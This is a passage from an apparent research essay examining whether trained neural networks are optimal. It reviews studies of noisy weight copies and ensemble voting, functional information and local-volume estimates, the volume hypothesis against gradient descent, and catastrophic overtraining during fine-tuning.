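So the rise from 0% to 64% may be partly because noise of 0.005 is destructive for a small model and mild for a large one. The same σ also moves larger models farther from their original weights, since noise in *d* weights has a total length of about σ√*d*, which is 112 for the smallest model and 894 for the largest. Nearly all the copies lie close to that distance, so we learn little from them about the inside of the ball. But Gan and Isola also found that δ(*m*) rises with model size for positive margins such as 5%, and mild noise on a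 slight slope could not produce gains that large.

### Specialists

Better neighbours could be better at everything, or each could be better at something. To find out, Gan and Isola scored 500 noisy copies on seven tasks, including programming, chemistry and putting the sentences of a story in order. They ranked the copies on each task and computed

*D* = 1 − (average correlation between the rankings for two different tasks)

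*D* is 0 if the same copies come top on every task, and 1 if doing well on one task is unrelated to doing well on the others. Gan and Isola found that *D* increases with model size, and concluded that the better neighbours are mostly specialists, which gain on some tasks and lose on others.

This measure alone can't distinguish specialists from lucky copies. If all the copies were equally good, their rankings would depend on which questions happened to suit them, so the rankings would be unrelated and *D* would be about 1. Larger models withstand the noise better, so their copies may well be closer to equal. We could rule out luck if the same copies came top again on fresh questions from the same task.

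### Nobody measured the loss

Gan and Isola claim that the pretraining objective "necessarily exhibits a local minimum at converged weights", but they report no pretraining loss for any of the noisy copies, and work on the edge of stability makes the claim doubtful. The models in their density measurements had also been instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to follow requests, so the pretraining loss wasn't the last objective they were trained on.

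*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) did measure pretraining loss after adding noise, though on other models and with other amounts of noise. The loss rose, and the rise for models trained with Muon increasingly exceeded the rise for those trained with AdamW, a standard optimiser, as the amount of pretraining text grew. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) proves, for a simplified linear model, that the loss after noise eventually rises as pretraining continues.

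A rise like this still doesn't show that the original weights are a local optimum. On average the slope cancels out, and

E[*L*(*w* + ε)] ≈ *L*(*w*) + σ²*h*/2

where *h* is the total curvature of the loss *L*. Noise therefore raises the average loss whenever the total curvature is upward, even if *w* is on a slope. Random noise is also very bad at detecting slopes. In a network with 7 billion weights, a random direction is typically about 84,000 times less steep than the gradient, since √(7 × 10⁹) ≈ 84,000. A thousand random copies could easily all have a higher loss while one small step of gradient descent would lower it.

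Training can also minimise the average loss over the ball. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes to train on the expected loss of noisy copies of the network, so that noise does less harm. The fitness metric for a network trained this way includes its neighbours' loss, so a single copy with a lower loss than the network's would not mean that training had failed.

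### How much of the gain is voting?

Gan and Isola turned their finding into a training method, RandOpt. It makes up to 5,000 noisy copies of the network, keeps the 50 that do best on 200 examples, and combines their answers to each new question by vote. With the same amount of training computation, it mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning. For a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, 19.0 percentage points of the improvement came from questions that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from questions it had got wrong.

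The ensemble's score, though, measures 50 networks voting together rather than one weight setting, and it can be much higher than the score of any network in the ensemble. Suppose each copy independently gives the right answer half the time and each of four wrong answers an eighth of the time. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound which implies that a vote among 50 such copies is right at least 88% of the time. This works even if no copy is better than the original, as long as the copies make different mistakes.

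Dufour and colleagues therefore kept the selection and the vote but stopped changing the weights, so every member of the ensemble ran the same network. They gave each member its own random list of biases to add to the *logits*, the scores a language model gives every token in its vocabulary before it chooses the next one. Each member kept its list for every step and every question, so some members used certain tokens slightly more often than others did.

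The table gives their results in percent for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights, on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

| Procedure | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | 63.3 | 87.5 |
| Original model, 50 random answers and a vote | 77.7 | 89.4 |
| Weight noise, best 50 of 1,000, vote | 74.7 | 89.8 |
| Weight noise, best 50 of 5,000, vote | 80.7 | 89.8 |
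| Random logit biases, best 50 of 1,000, vote | 81.3 | 91.9 |
| One network with averaged weights | 62.0 | 87.6 |

On MATH-500, the frozen model gained 18.0 points, while weight noise gained 11.4 with the same number of candidates. With five times as many candidates, weight noise gained nearly as much as the frozen model. Voting without selection or persistent biases gained 14.4 points.

The 81.3% against 74.7% result is one of the more favourable comparisons for the biases. When Dufour and colleagues ran Gan and Isola's own code with 5,000 candidates for each method, they found no statistically significant difference between the methods on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Each method won three of the other six. The biases are thus about as good as weight noise, and they don't have to be better for the argument to hold.

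Selection matters more when the original model is weak. On Countdown, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights originally scored 12.5%. Voting alone reached at most 34.3%, and selected weight noise reached 37.4%. But selection can also favor weight settings that score well without solving the task. On a chemistry task with ten possible classes, selection and voting with weight noise raised the same model's score from 6.3% to 31.9%, exactly the score it would get by always naming the most common class.

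Gan and Isola had included a voting baseline and found it much weaker. They report 66.8% for voting alone with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on Countdown, while Dufour and colleagues got 92.0%. Much of the dispute is about this baseline. If the higher figure is right, RandOpt's success is poor evidence that there are better networks nearby.

Solution density is a separate question because it concerns single networks. Dufour and colleagues argue that small changes to the weights act mostly by shifting the logits. A linear approximation to those shifts correctly predicted 89.7% of the token changes at σ = 0.001, the noise size in most of their experiments. Gan and Isola measured density at σ = 0.005, and the approximation did much worse near that size, predicting only 47.2% of the changes at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. Dufour and colleagues also tested no networks larger than 7 billion weights, and they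 say their results don't rule out useful structure around the weights.

### Testing the winners again

A direct test is to rescore the best noisy copies on questions that weren't used to choose them. Dufour and colleagues did this for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on Countdown. The best copy beat the original by 11 points on the selection examples and by 2.4 points on held-out ones, so most of the 11-point lead came from picking the luckiest of many candidates. In a separate check on 200 held-out problems, top copies averaged 69.7%, random copies 69.4% and the original 67.7%. These differences are too small to be convincing with only 200 problems.

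In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the test on 18 language models. They made 300 noisy copies of each model at each of six noise sizes. They chose the 20 copies that scored best on 32 GSM8K problems and tested those on 64 others. A copy counted as an *expert* if it still wrote fluently and beat the original by at least 10 points on the new problems.

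On average, 20% of the selected copies passed, or about 4 of the original 300. The pass rate was 87% in two models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3.5-9B, but 3% or less in ten of the 18 models. Gröger and colleagues ran the same kind of search for nine other behaviours, such as answering in French or repeating the last word of the input, and the average pass rate was 1.3%.

With 64 problems, a gain of 10 points means seven more correct answers. Suppose a copy is no better than the original but its result differs on 16 problems, each equally likely to be a gain or a loss. It would pass about 4% of the time. The ten models at 3% or below therefore give no good evidence of experts, although they may have neighbours with smaller real gains. Chance can't explain 87%, so at least some networks do have many neighbours that are much better at GSM8K. Some of those neighbours may only have fixed the answer format,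 which accounted for many of the gains in Gan and Isola's breakdown.

Gröger and colleagues chose the noise sizes separately for each model, and the trend with model size is hard to see in their results. The figure was 12% for the 27-billion-weight model and 25% for a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, both far below the figure for the 3-billion-weight model. These results don't clearly contradict Gan and Isola, because a stronger model has less room to gain 10 points, but they suggest that using one noise size for all models made the trend look clearer than it is.

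Further training finds better networks much more reliably than guessing does. Across 17 tasks and the same 18 models, Gröger and colleagues raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.5% with *LoRA*, a method that trains a small correction to the existing weight matrices. They reached 74.6% by learning only one fixed vector per layer, which they added to the network's internal activity on every input. They interpret this as evidence that the original network already had the ability and needed only a small adjustment to use it. (Most of these models have no weights that could hold such a vector, so adding one arguably creates a new architecture. LoRA keeps the original architecture.) Even without gradients, an evolutionary search in Gan and Isola's experiments raised a single Qwen2.5-3B network from 10.0% to 55.6% on Countdown. A network can thus have few better neighbours in its small ball and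 still be far from the best in its further-training set. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) studies an approach between guessing and further training, a guided search for one good neighbour instead of blind guesses and a vote.

### Optimal by which metric?

Pretraining combines many tasks into one loss. Write it as a weighted average, *L* = Σ *pₖLₖ*, where *Lₖ* is the loss on task *k* and *pₖ* is that task's share of the training data. At a local optimum of *L* the gradients cancel:

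Σ *pₖ*∇*Lₖ* = 0

The tasks' separate gradients need not be zero. Suppose there is a single weight *w* and two equally common tasks, with losses (*w* − 1)² and (*w* + 1)². Their average is lowest at *w* = 0, where both losses are 1. At *w* = 0.1, the first loss falls to 0.81, the second rises to 1.21, and the average rises to 1.01. Any small change from *w* = 0 lowers one task's loss and raises the other's, so all the neighbours are specialists.

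Gan and Isola offer the same explanation for their results, and a small experiment of theirs supports it. They trained networks to continue curves, then tested whether noisy copies of each network continued straight lines better than the original did. Some copies were clearly better when the original had trained on a mixture of sine waves, square waves, lines and other shapes. No copy was noticeably better when the original had trained only on lines, because it already continued them almost perfectly. Every copy of an untrained network was bad.

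A network can be locally optimal by the metric it was trained on and still have many better neighbours by the metric we test. Local optimality does guarantee that no small change gives a first-order improvement on every task in the mixture at once, because the weighted slopes *pₖ*∇*Lₖ*·*v* add up to zero for any direction *v*. If one task improves to first order, another has to get worse. If training stops short of a local optimum, a small step might improve all the tasks together.

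Even this guarantee covers only tasks that the training loss can distinguish. The green tile was always the exit in agent A's training mazes, so A could be at a local optimum of its reward and still have neighbouring weight settings that earn just as much reward in training and escape many more of the new mazes.

A testable claim about neighbours therefore has to specify the metric, the size of the change and the margin. One such claim is that fewer than 1% of random changes with σ = 0.001 raise a model's accuracy on new GSM8K problems by 5 points. If we tried 300 such changes and none of them did so, we could accept the claim with 95% confidence, as long as we used enough problems to measure a 5-point difference.

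## How rare are weight settings that do as well?

The widest reference class for a fixed architecture is the set of all its possible weight settings. We can ask what fraction of them score at least as well as the trained network, even though we can't list them all.

### Counting in bits

This fraction is the *q* of the five-part claim. For a trained network it is usually so small that its logarithm is easier to handle. *Functional information* is

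*I* = −log₂ *q*

so each halving of *q* adds one bit. Szostak introduced the measure in 2003 for RNA molecules that bind to a target, and *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007) extends it to any system with many possible configurations. If every configuration does as well, the functional information is zero. If only one configuration out of *N* does, it is log₂ *N*, the largest possible value when all *N* count equally.

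The paper's example is a ten-letter message that has to bring the fire brigade to the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. About 1,000 of the 26¹⁰ possible strings might work, including FIREONMAIN and some misspellings, so a working message has about 37 bits of functional information (the paper gives 36). Padding doesn't change the functional information. If some 22-letter message works whatever comes after it, each extra letter multiplies both the number of working strings and the total by 26. Similarly, adding weights that have no effect on a network's outputs enlarges the reference class without making good performance rarer.

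A test of ten yes-or-no questions has 1,024 possible lists of answers. Suppose the reference class is all of them, equally weighted. Only one list gets all ten right, so a perfect score has *q* = 1/1,024, or 10 bits. Ten other lists get exactly nine right, so 11 lists do at least that well, and a score of nine has *q* = 11/1,024, or about 6.5 bits.

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) used the same formula to measure how strongly a mind, or any other process, steers the world towards what it prefers. He ranks the possible outcomes by preference, finds the share at least as good as the one achieved, and takes minus the base-2 logarithm of that share. Calculating the share again requires a measure, which he describes as the probabilities that would hold without any optimisation. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such proposals, likewise assumes a default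 distribution.

In a reply to the post, one reader compared a landscape with one hill to an equally large landscape with many. The highest point is equally rare in both, but walking uphill is sure to reach it only in the landscape with one hill. Yudkowsky answered that the formula was not meant to measure effort. So a network's functional information doesn't measure how hard the network was to train.

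Another reader pointed out that a rare outcome can be evidence against optimisation. If any real optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome with only 10 bits suggests that no optimiser produced it, even though it had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening by luck. By the same reasoning, if a language model outscores only 99.9% of random weight settings, its training has probably failed.

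### What counts as a random weight setting?

A very small network shows how much the choice of measure matters. It has one weight, *t*, and answers yes to every number above *t*. The test items are the numbers 1 to 10, and the right answer is yes only for 8, 9 and 10. The network answers all ten correctly if *t* is at least 7 and below 8.

| What we draw at random | Chance of ten right answers | Functional information |
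|---|---|---|
| Any list of ten answers | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| One of the 11 lists this network can produce | 1/11 | 3.5 bits |
| *t*, uniformly between 0 and 100 | 1/100 | 6.6 bits |
| *t*, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 39.5 bits |

The network and its score are the same in every row. If we draw *t* uniformly between 0 and 1,000 instead, the 6.6 bits become 10 bits. No distribution is uniform over all numbers, so anyone who talks about "a random weight setting" has to pick a range or a distribution. The usual choice is the *initialisation distribution*, from which the training program draws the starting weights.

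When *t* is uniform between 0 and 100, the network answers no to every item 90% of the time, although this is only one of the 11 functions it can compute. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reviews earlier work on a similar bias in larger networks, called *simplicity bias*. In these networks, the probability of getting a given function from random weights varies by orders of magnitude and falls roughly exponentially as the function becomes more complex. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) points out that random networks can favour constant answers so strongly that they fit a few training items less often than coin flips would.

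If every function were equally likely, one that fit the training data would be no more likely to be right on new data. Suppose we draw random lists of 20 yes-or-no answers and keep only those with the first ten right. The other ten answers will still be right half the time on average. Random weights can do better because they produce simple functions more often, but this helps only when the function we want is among those they produce more often.

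A standard argument in learning theory, which Pakman and colleagues connect to random sampling, shows how much it can help. Suppose a random weight setting computes exactly the right function with probability *p*. A function with a true error rate above ε fits *n* independent training items with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ. The right function always fits. So among the weight settings that fit, the share with an error rate above ε is, on average over training sets,

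at most (1 − ε)ⁿ / *p*

If the right function has 20 bits of functional information (*p* = 2⁻²⁰) and ε is 10%, 176 training examples bring this bound down to 1%. If it has 100 bits, we need 702. The number of examples that guarantees good results from random sampling therefore grows roughly in proportion to the functional information, and the number of weights doesn't appear in the bound.

### One in 10 to the power of 360 million

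In practice nobody can find *q* for a language model by drawing random weights, because a successful draw would never come. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from the trained network instead and measure how far its weights can move before its behaviour changes. They call the result the *local volume*. When the measure is the initialisation distribution, the local volume is the probability that one random draw lands in the region around the trained weights. They applied the method to Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, as follows:

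1. They chose some inputs and a cutoff. The inputs were 20 text sequences with 10,926 tokens in total. The cutoff was an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01 nats between the trained network's predictions and those of the altered network.
2. They picked a random direction in the space of weights and moved the trained weights along it. A binary search found the distance *r* at which the divergence reached the cutoff.
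3. They repeated this for many directions.
4. They turned the distances into a volume. With *n* weights and a uniform measure, the volume is the average of *rⁿ* times the volume of a ball of radius 1. To get a probability, they also weighted the points along each line by the initialisation distribution.

The resulting estimate is

Pr(Pythia 31M) ≈ 1 / 10^(3.6 × 10⁸)

or about 1.2 billion bits. Scherlis and Belrose compare this to correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

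The fourth step is the hard one because *n* is so large. A distance 1% longer than another contributes about 10^134,000 times as much to the average. Nearly all the volume therefore comes from the few directions in which the weights can move furthest, and randomly chosen directions almost never include them.

For example, suppose the region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with half of its half-axes of length 1 and half of length 100. A ball of the same volume would have a radius of 10, the geometric mean of those lengths. A random direction has a component along all the short axes, so a line from the center in that direction leaves the ellipsoid at a distance of only about 1.4. A volume estimate based on typical directions would therefore be too small by a factor of about 10^849.

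Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling flatter directions more often and then correcting for the uneven sampling. They find these directions using running averages that Adam, a common optimiser, already keeps during training. They can still easily underestimate the volume, but they are very unlikely to overestimate it by much, because the chance of an estimate 10^*m* times too large is at most 1 in 10^*m*. The figure for Pythia is therefore a lower bound on the probability, and nobody knows how far below the true value it lies.

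The estimate is about 39 bits per weight, although computers usually store a weight in 32 bits or fewer. If we drew uniformly from all networks storable in that format, the estimate could not exceed 32 bits per weight. The initialisation distribution can give a higher figure because it makes large weights extremely improbable, and training may have produced many of them. Underestimating the volume also raises the figure.

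The estimate also depends on the cutoff for how similar the behaviour has to be. The local volume was roughly proportional to the cutoff raised to the power *n*/2, so a cutoff ten times stricter would lower the estimated probability by about 15 million orders of magnitude. That is only about 4% of the exponent, but "the probability of sampling Pythia" still has no definite value until someone fixes the cutoff.

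### The same behaviour or the same score?

Local volume counts networks that behave almost exactly like the trained one, while *q* counts all those that score at least as well. Suppose a network gets nine answers right on the ten-question test. Only one list of answers matches the network's own, so matching its behaviour takes 10 bits. Eleven lists score at least as well, so matching or beating its score takes only about 6.5 bits. The Pythia estimate similarly overstates how rare good performance is, because many other networks may make different predictions that are just as good.

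The region also leaves out any network that we can't reach in a straight line from the trained weights without crossing the cutoff. This excludes most copies with reordered units, though including them would barely change an exponent of 360 million. Networks that compute different functions equally well could change it much more, and nobody has counted them. The region where the loss stays low is closer to what *q* requires, but Scherlis and Belrose chose to measure the region where behaviour stays similar because it is more compact and therefore easier to measure.

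A rarer network can perform worse than a more common one. Scherlis and Belrose trained two copies of ConvNeXt Atto, an image network with 3.4 million weights, on CIFAR10. They "poisoned" one copy by adding a loss term that trained it to do badly on a separate set of images. Both reached a low training loss, but the poisoned network did worse on new images. It also had the smaller local volume, which makes it the rarer of the two by this measure.

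For much of training, the poisoned network had the larger local volume. Its volume fell below the other network's only at around 30,000 steps, when the two networks' losses on the test images and on the poison images also diverged sharply. Scherlis and Belrose's explanation is that the poisoned term at first slowed all learning, and that the network later overfitted, which requires more precise weights.

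Pythia's local volume also shrank during training, as the model improved. A network can thus become rarer by learning something useful or something harmful, and we need a score to tell which. The comparison between the two image networks is fairly weak evidence, since it covers one architecture and compares two lower bounds, which may not be equally close to the true volumes. But the poisoned network had the smaller estimated volume both with and without the correction for flat directions.

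### Does gradient descent add anything to guessing?

Training seldom finds weight settings that fit the training data but do badly on new data. One explanation is that gradient descent avoids them. Chiang and colleagues (2022) proposed another, which they called the *volume hypothesis*. It holds that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that don't. Gradient descent would then succeed simply by finding a setting that fits the training data.

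Scherlis and Belrose separate the two explanations with an identity. For any region *A* of weight settings,

log P(training ends in *A*) = log *μ*₀(*A*) + log *d*(*A*)

Here *μ*₀(*A*) is the probability that the starting weights fall in *A*, and *d*(*A*) is how many times more likely the final weights are to fall there. Suppose two regions fit the training data equally well, but the one with good test scores has a thousand times the volume of the other. Training would have to favour the smaller region by a factor of a thousand to make the two outcomes equally likely. According to the volume hypothesis, differences in *μ*₀ usually matter more than differences in *d*.

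Chiang and colleagues tested the hypothesis with *Guess and Check*, which draws random weights until a network classifies every training item correctly. They reported that the sampled networks generalised about as well as networks trained by gradient descent. Peleg and Hein attributed this result partly to a poor choice of starting weights.

In their version, 2,000 small image networks learned to distinguish handwritten 0s from 7s using 16 training images. When each starting weight came from the range −1 to 1, as in the original experiment, stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which uses a few examples at each step) averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and sampling averaged 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, SGD's average rose to 96.3%, while sampling's hardly changed.

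Multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant doesn't change which class these networks choose, but it changes the loss. With large weights, a network that classifies every training image correctly already has a very low loss, so the gradients are tiny and training practically stops. Sampling doesn't use the loss, so the scale doesn't affect the sampled networks. Peleg and Hein also ran SGD from sampled networks that already fitted the training images perfectly, and this improved the test accuracy of almost all of them.

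With small training sets, SGD didn't find the best available weight settings either. When Peleg and Hein trained their narrowest network on 400 images, it fitted them all and did better on new images than the same architecture had after training on the small sets.

Making the networks wider helped SGD but left sampling about the same. Making them deeper hurt sampling, while SGD got worse or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. They could test only two classes and at most 32 training images, because guessing quickly becomes impractical. A random function fits *n* two-class images with probability 1/2ⁿ, or about 1 in 4.3 billion for 32 images.

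### Width and depth in a case simple enough to prove

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that sampling can be worse than gradient descent. The paper studies *matrix factorisation*, where the task is to recover a hidden matrix from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. The "network" is a product of weight matrices, sometimes with a nonlinear function between them.

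In their experiments on width, the hidden matrix was 5 by 5 and the training data were 15 measurements. The matrix has 25 entries, so ten dimensions remained unmeasured. It had *rank one*, meaning that its rows are all multiples of a single row. Such a matrix has only nine free numbers, so 15 measurements can be enough for a method that favours low rank.

As the weight matrices get wider, the entries of their random product behave more and more like independent, normally distributed numbers. Fitting the 15 measurements then gives no information about the other ten dimensions. Alexander and colleagues proved that, in the limit, sampling weights until they fit the data generalises no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent does well in a two-layer case of the same problem.

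Depth had the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one, as was the correct matrix. With *d* layers, the probability that a sampled solution fits the measurements but generalises badly falls at least as fast as 1/*d*, so very deep products generalise almost perfectly.

Both theorems have narrow conditions. The result on width requires an antisymmetric activation function, such as tanh, which rules out the ReLU common in image networks. The result on depth requires linear layers and a hidden matrix of rank one. A preference for rank one would have no obvious benefit if the hidden matrix had a higher rank. This may help explain why depth improved sampling here but harmed it in Peleg and Hein's image networks, though nobody has shown that it does.

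### Thirty, three hundred and six hundred images

Pakman and colleagues asked whether the amount of training data explains why different tests of the volume hypothesis disagree. Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 images and found that sampling did badly. Yang and colleagues (2026) had used much more data and a method from molecular physics, and found that in many cases the most common networks with low training loss did at least as well as networks from carefully tuned SGD.

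Pakman and colleagues used small networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1, so the reference class is finite and the uniform measure is well defined. The networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) into ten classes. The basic network had 75,958 weights, a deeper one had 76,282 and a wider one had 151,862, so even the smallest reference class contains 2^75,958 networks. Each network was trained on 30, 300 or 600 images.

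Random guessing would never fit 600 images, so Pakman and colleagues estimated *g*(*A*, *Q*), the number of weight settings with training accuracy *A* and test accuracy *Q*, using the *Wang–Landau algorithm*. The algorithm starts from a guess at *g* and repeatedly proposes flipping a few weights. It accepts the change with probability

min(1, *g*(*A*, *Q*) / *g*(*A′*, *Q′*))

where *A′* and *Q′* are the accuracies after the flip. This steers the search towards combinations of accuracies that it believes to be rare. After each step, it raises its estimate of *g* for the current combination, which makes a return there less likely. Once it has visited all the combinations about equally often, it makes the adjustments smaller and starts counting visits again. The final values of *g* show how common each combination is relative to the others. The slowest run took 645 hours.

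Among the networks that fit every training image, one test accuracy is by far the most common. Random sampling would almost always give a network with an accuracy close to this value, so Pakman and colleagues use it as the result of sampling. Each cell of the table lists three test accuracies, in percent, for sampling, gradient descent on all the training images at once, and SGD on small batches, in that order.

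| Network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, basic | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion, basic | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
| Fashion, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
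| Fashion, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

With 600 MNIST training images, most of the performance comes from the architecture together with the data. If all functions were equally likely, networks that fit the training images would get about 10% on new ones. Sampling the weights of the basic network gives 75.0%, and gradient descent adds 13.5 points. With 30 training images, sampling gives only 28.5%, and gradient descent adds 30.2 points.

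Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's advantage generally shrinks as the amount of data grows. Full-batch gradient descent leads by 21.2 to 30.2 points with 30 images and by 5.4 to 13.5 points with 600. Between 300 and 600 images, however, its lead grows from 8.3 to 12.6 points for the deeper network on MNIST, and SGD's lead grows slightly in three of the six rows.

Whether gradient descent's advantage shrinks with more images also depends on how we measure it. On MNIST with 30 images, sampled networks of the basic type make 1.7 times as many errors as those from full-batch gradient descent, and with 600 images they make 2.2 times as many. This ratio rises between 30 and 600 images for all three MNIST networks and falls for all three Fashion-MNIST networks.

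The curves of *g* also become more sharply peaked as the training set grows, so the networks that fit the data have increasingly similar test accuracies. A 10-point lead over the typical network may then be much rarer than with less data. Gradient descent's margin can therefore shrink without its *q* among the fitting networks increasing.

With up to 600 images, gradient descent found networks that were much better than typical ones. Pakman and colleagues caution that binary networks of this size differ from ordinary ones. Nobody has run a comparable test on a large language model, so we don't know how much of its performance random sampling would reproduce.

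### Generalising well to what?

Pakman and colleagues also have a more basic objection, that the volume hypothesis is "either tautological or ill-defined" as a fundamental explanation. Whether a network generalises well depends on the target we evaluate it against, and the training data don't determine that target. They prefer to explain good performance by simplicity bias, since we can define the probability of each function without referring to a test set. On this view, when well-generalising networks take up most of the volume, they do so because the target is among the functions the architecture favours.

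Whether the volume hypothesis holds for the maze agents can depend on the target we score them on. Suppose we drew random weight settings until we had many agents that reached the green tile in all 100 training mazes. Suppose also that in the new mazes, 90% of these agents went to the green tile and 10% went to the exit. The hypothesis would be true of them if we scored them on held-out reward and false if we scored them on reaching the exit.

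## Is the final checkpoint the best one of its run?

A training run passes through thousands of weight settings, and developers often save some of them as checkpoints. Checkpoints from the same run make a convenient reference class because they share an architecture, a seed and a training objective. The first checkpoint, the starting weights, is the easiest for the final one to beat.

With a small step size η, each step of gradient descent changes the loss by about −η‖∇*L*‖², which is never positive. If the training loss is no lower after thousands of steps, there is probably a bug. Random starting weights are also a very weak baseline. They score about 10% on a ten-class image test, so a network that scores 20% has doubled its score but is still nearly useless.

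Beating the starting weights therefore shows little more than that training improved the score it was optimizing. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels gained about 90 points on the training images and nothing on new ones. The starting weights can even score higher than the trained ones on a metric that training didn't use. In the invented mazes, the untrained agent reached 6 exits and agent A reached 3.

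The comparison is more informative when the starting weights come from an earlier stage of training, because a base model can already do a lot. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) *fine-tuned* four language models with about a billion weights each, that is, trained them further on a smaller, specialised dataset. The models got better at the new data, but all four got worse on a set of six general tests.

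### When the held-out loss turns upwards

A run can also continue past its best checkpoint. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) trained a language model for 100 passes over roughly a fortieth of the recommended amount of text. The loss on held-out text was lowest after pass 16, at 4.015, then rose for the rest of the run and ended well above that of a model trained for a single pass.

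The usual remedy is *early stopping*, which keeps the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss. That checkpoint's score then needs confirming on fresh data, since picking the best of many checkpoints favours lucky ones. Early stopping also works only if developers track the right metric.

### A better base model that fine-tunes worse

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* reports a problem that the held-out loss would not have revealed. The researchers took checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. They tuned the learning rate (the step size) separately for each checkpoint and averaged the results of three runs.

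Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints kept improving up to the end of the run at 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the final checkpoint did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the checkpoint from 2.3 trillion tokens, and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it was only about as good as the checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens, halfway through the run.

The researchers call this *catastrophic overtraining*, though the loss was only 2 or 3%. It appeared only beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, when the model had seen more than a hundred times the usual 20 tokens per weight. They didn't find it in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The effect also depended on the task. When they taught OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, later checkpoints still did better at that but lost more of their ability on some text tests.

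Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes the weights more fragile. The pretraining loss after fine-tuning is the loss before fine-tuning plus the increase that fine-tuning causes. Longer pretraining lowers the initial loss but makes the increase larger, so the sum can fall and then rise.

Their proof for a linear network of two *d* by *d* weight matrices, with random noise in place of fine-tuning, shows how this can happen. The network learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the ordinary loss by σ², but it requires larger weights, which amplify the noise. If the noise has standard deviation γ, then in the simplest case the average loss after noise changes by

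(2*d*γ² − σ)σ

Suppose 2*d*γ² = 1 and the features have strengths 4, 2 and 0.5. Learning them lowers the ordinary loss by 16, 4 and 0.25 respectively, and changes the loss after noise is added to the weights by −12, −2 and +0.25. Learning the third feature therefore makes the network perform worse if its weights are going to be disturbed.

### Too many tokens or too small a step?

Rofin and colleagues reproduced the growing damage but attributed most of it to the learning rate, which developers usually lower towards the end of pretraining. Gradient descent with learning rate η can't settle where the curvature is above 2/η, so lowering η lets the weights move into more sharply curved regions, where a small change in the weights does more harm.

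Two of the models Rofin and colleagues studied, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, trained at a constant learning rate for most of the run. Their sensitivity to noise stayed flat until the rate came down, then rose steeply. In SmolLM3-3B, the damage from fine-tuning jumped at the same point. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

The learning rate may not be the whole explanation. The overtraining study also included small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, trained on between 4 and 128 billion tokens. The learning rate fell to zero in every run, and the models trained on more tokens were still more fragile. However, a longer run on such a schedule also takes more steps at each low learning rate, so these experiments don't fully separate the effect of the learning rate from that of more tokens.

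In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers tried to prevent this damage by pretraining with an optimiser that favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. They compared it with a standard optimiser by fine-tuning two 60-million-weight models, one from each, on computer code until both reached the same loss on code. Pretraining loss rose by 0.5 in the model pretrained with the standard optimiser, but by only 0.1 in the other model. They then took OLMo-2-1B, which had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, and used the method for only the last 50 billion tokens of training. The drop in general ability was 31% smaller after fine-tuning on maths, and 40% smaller after compressing each weight to 4 bits.

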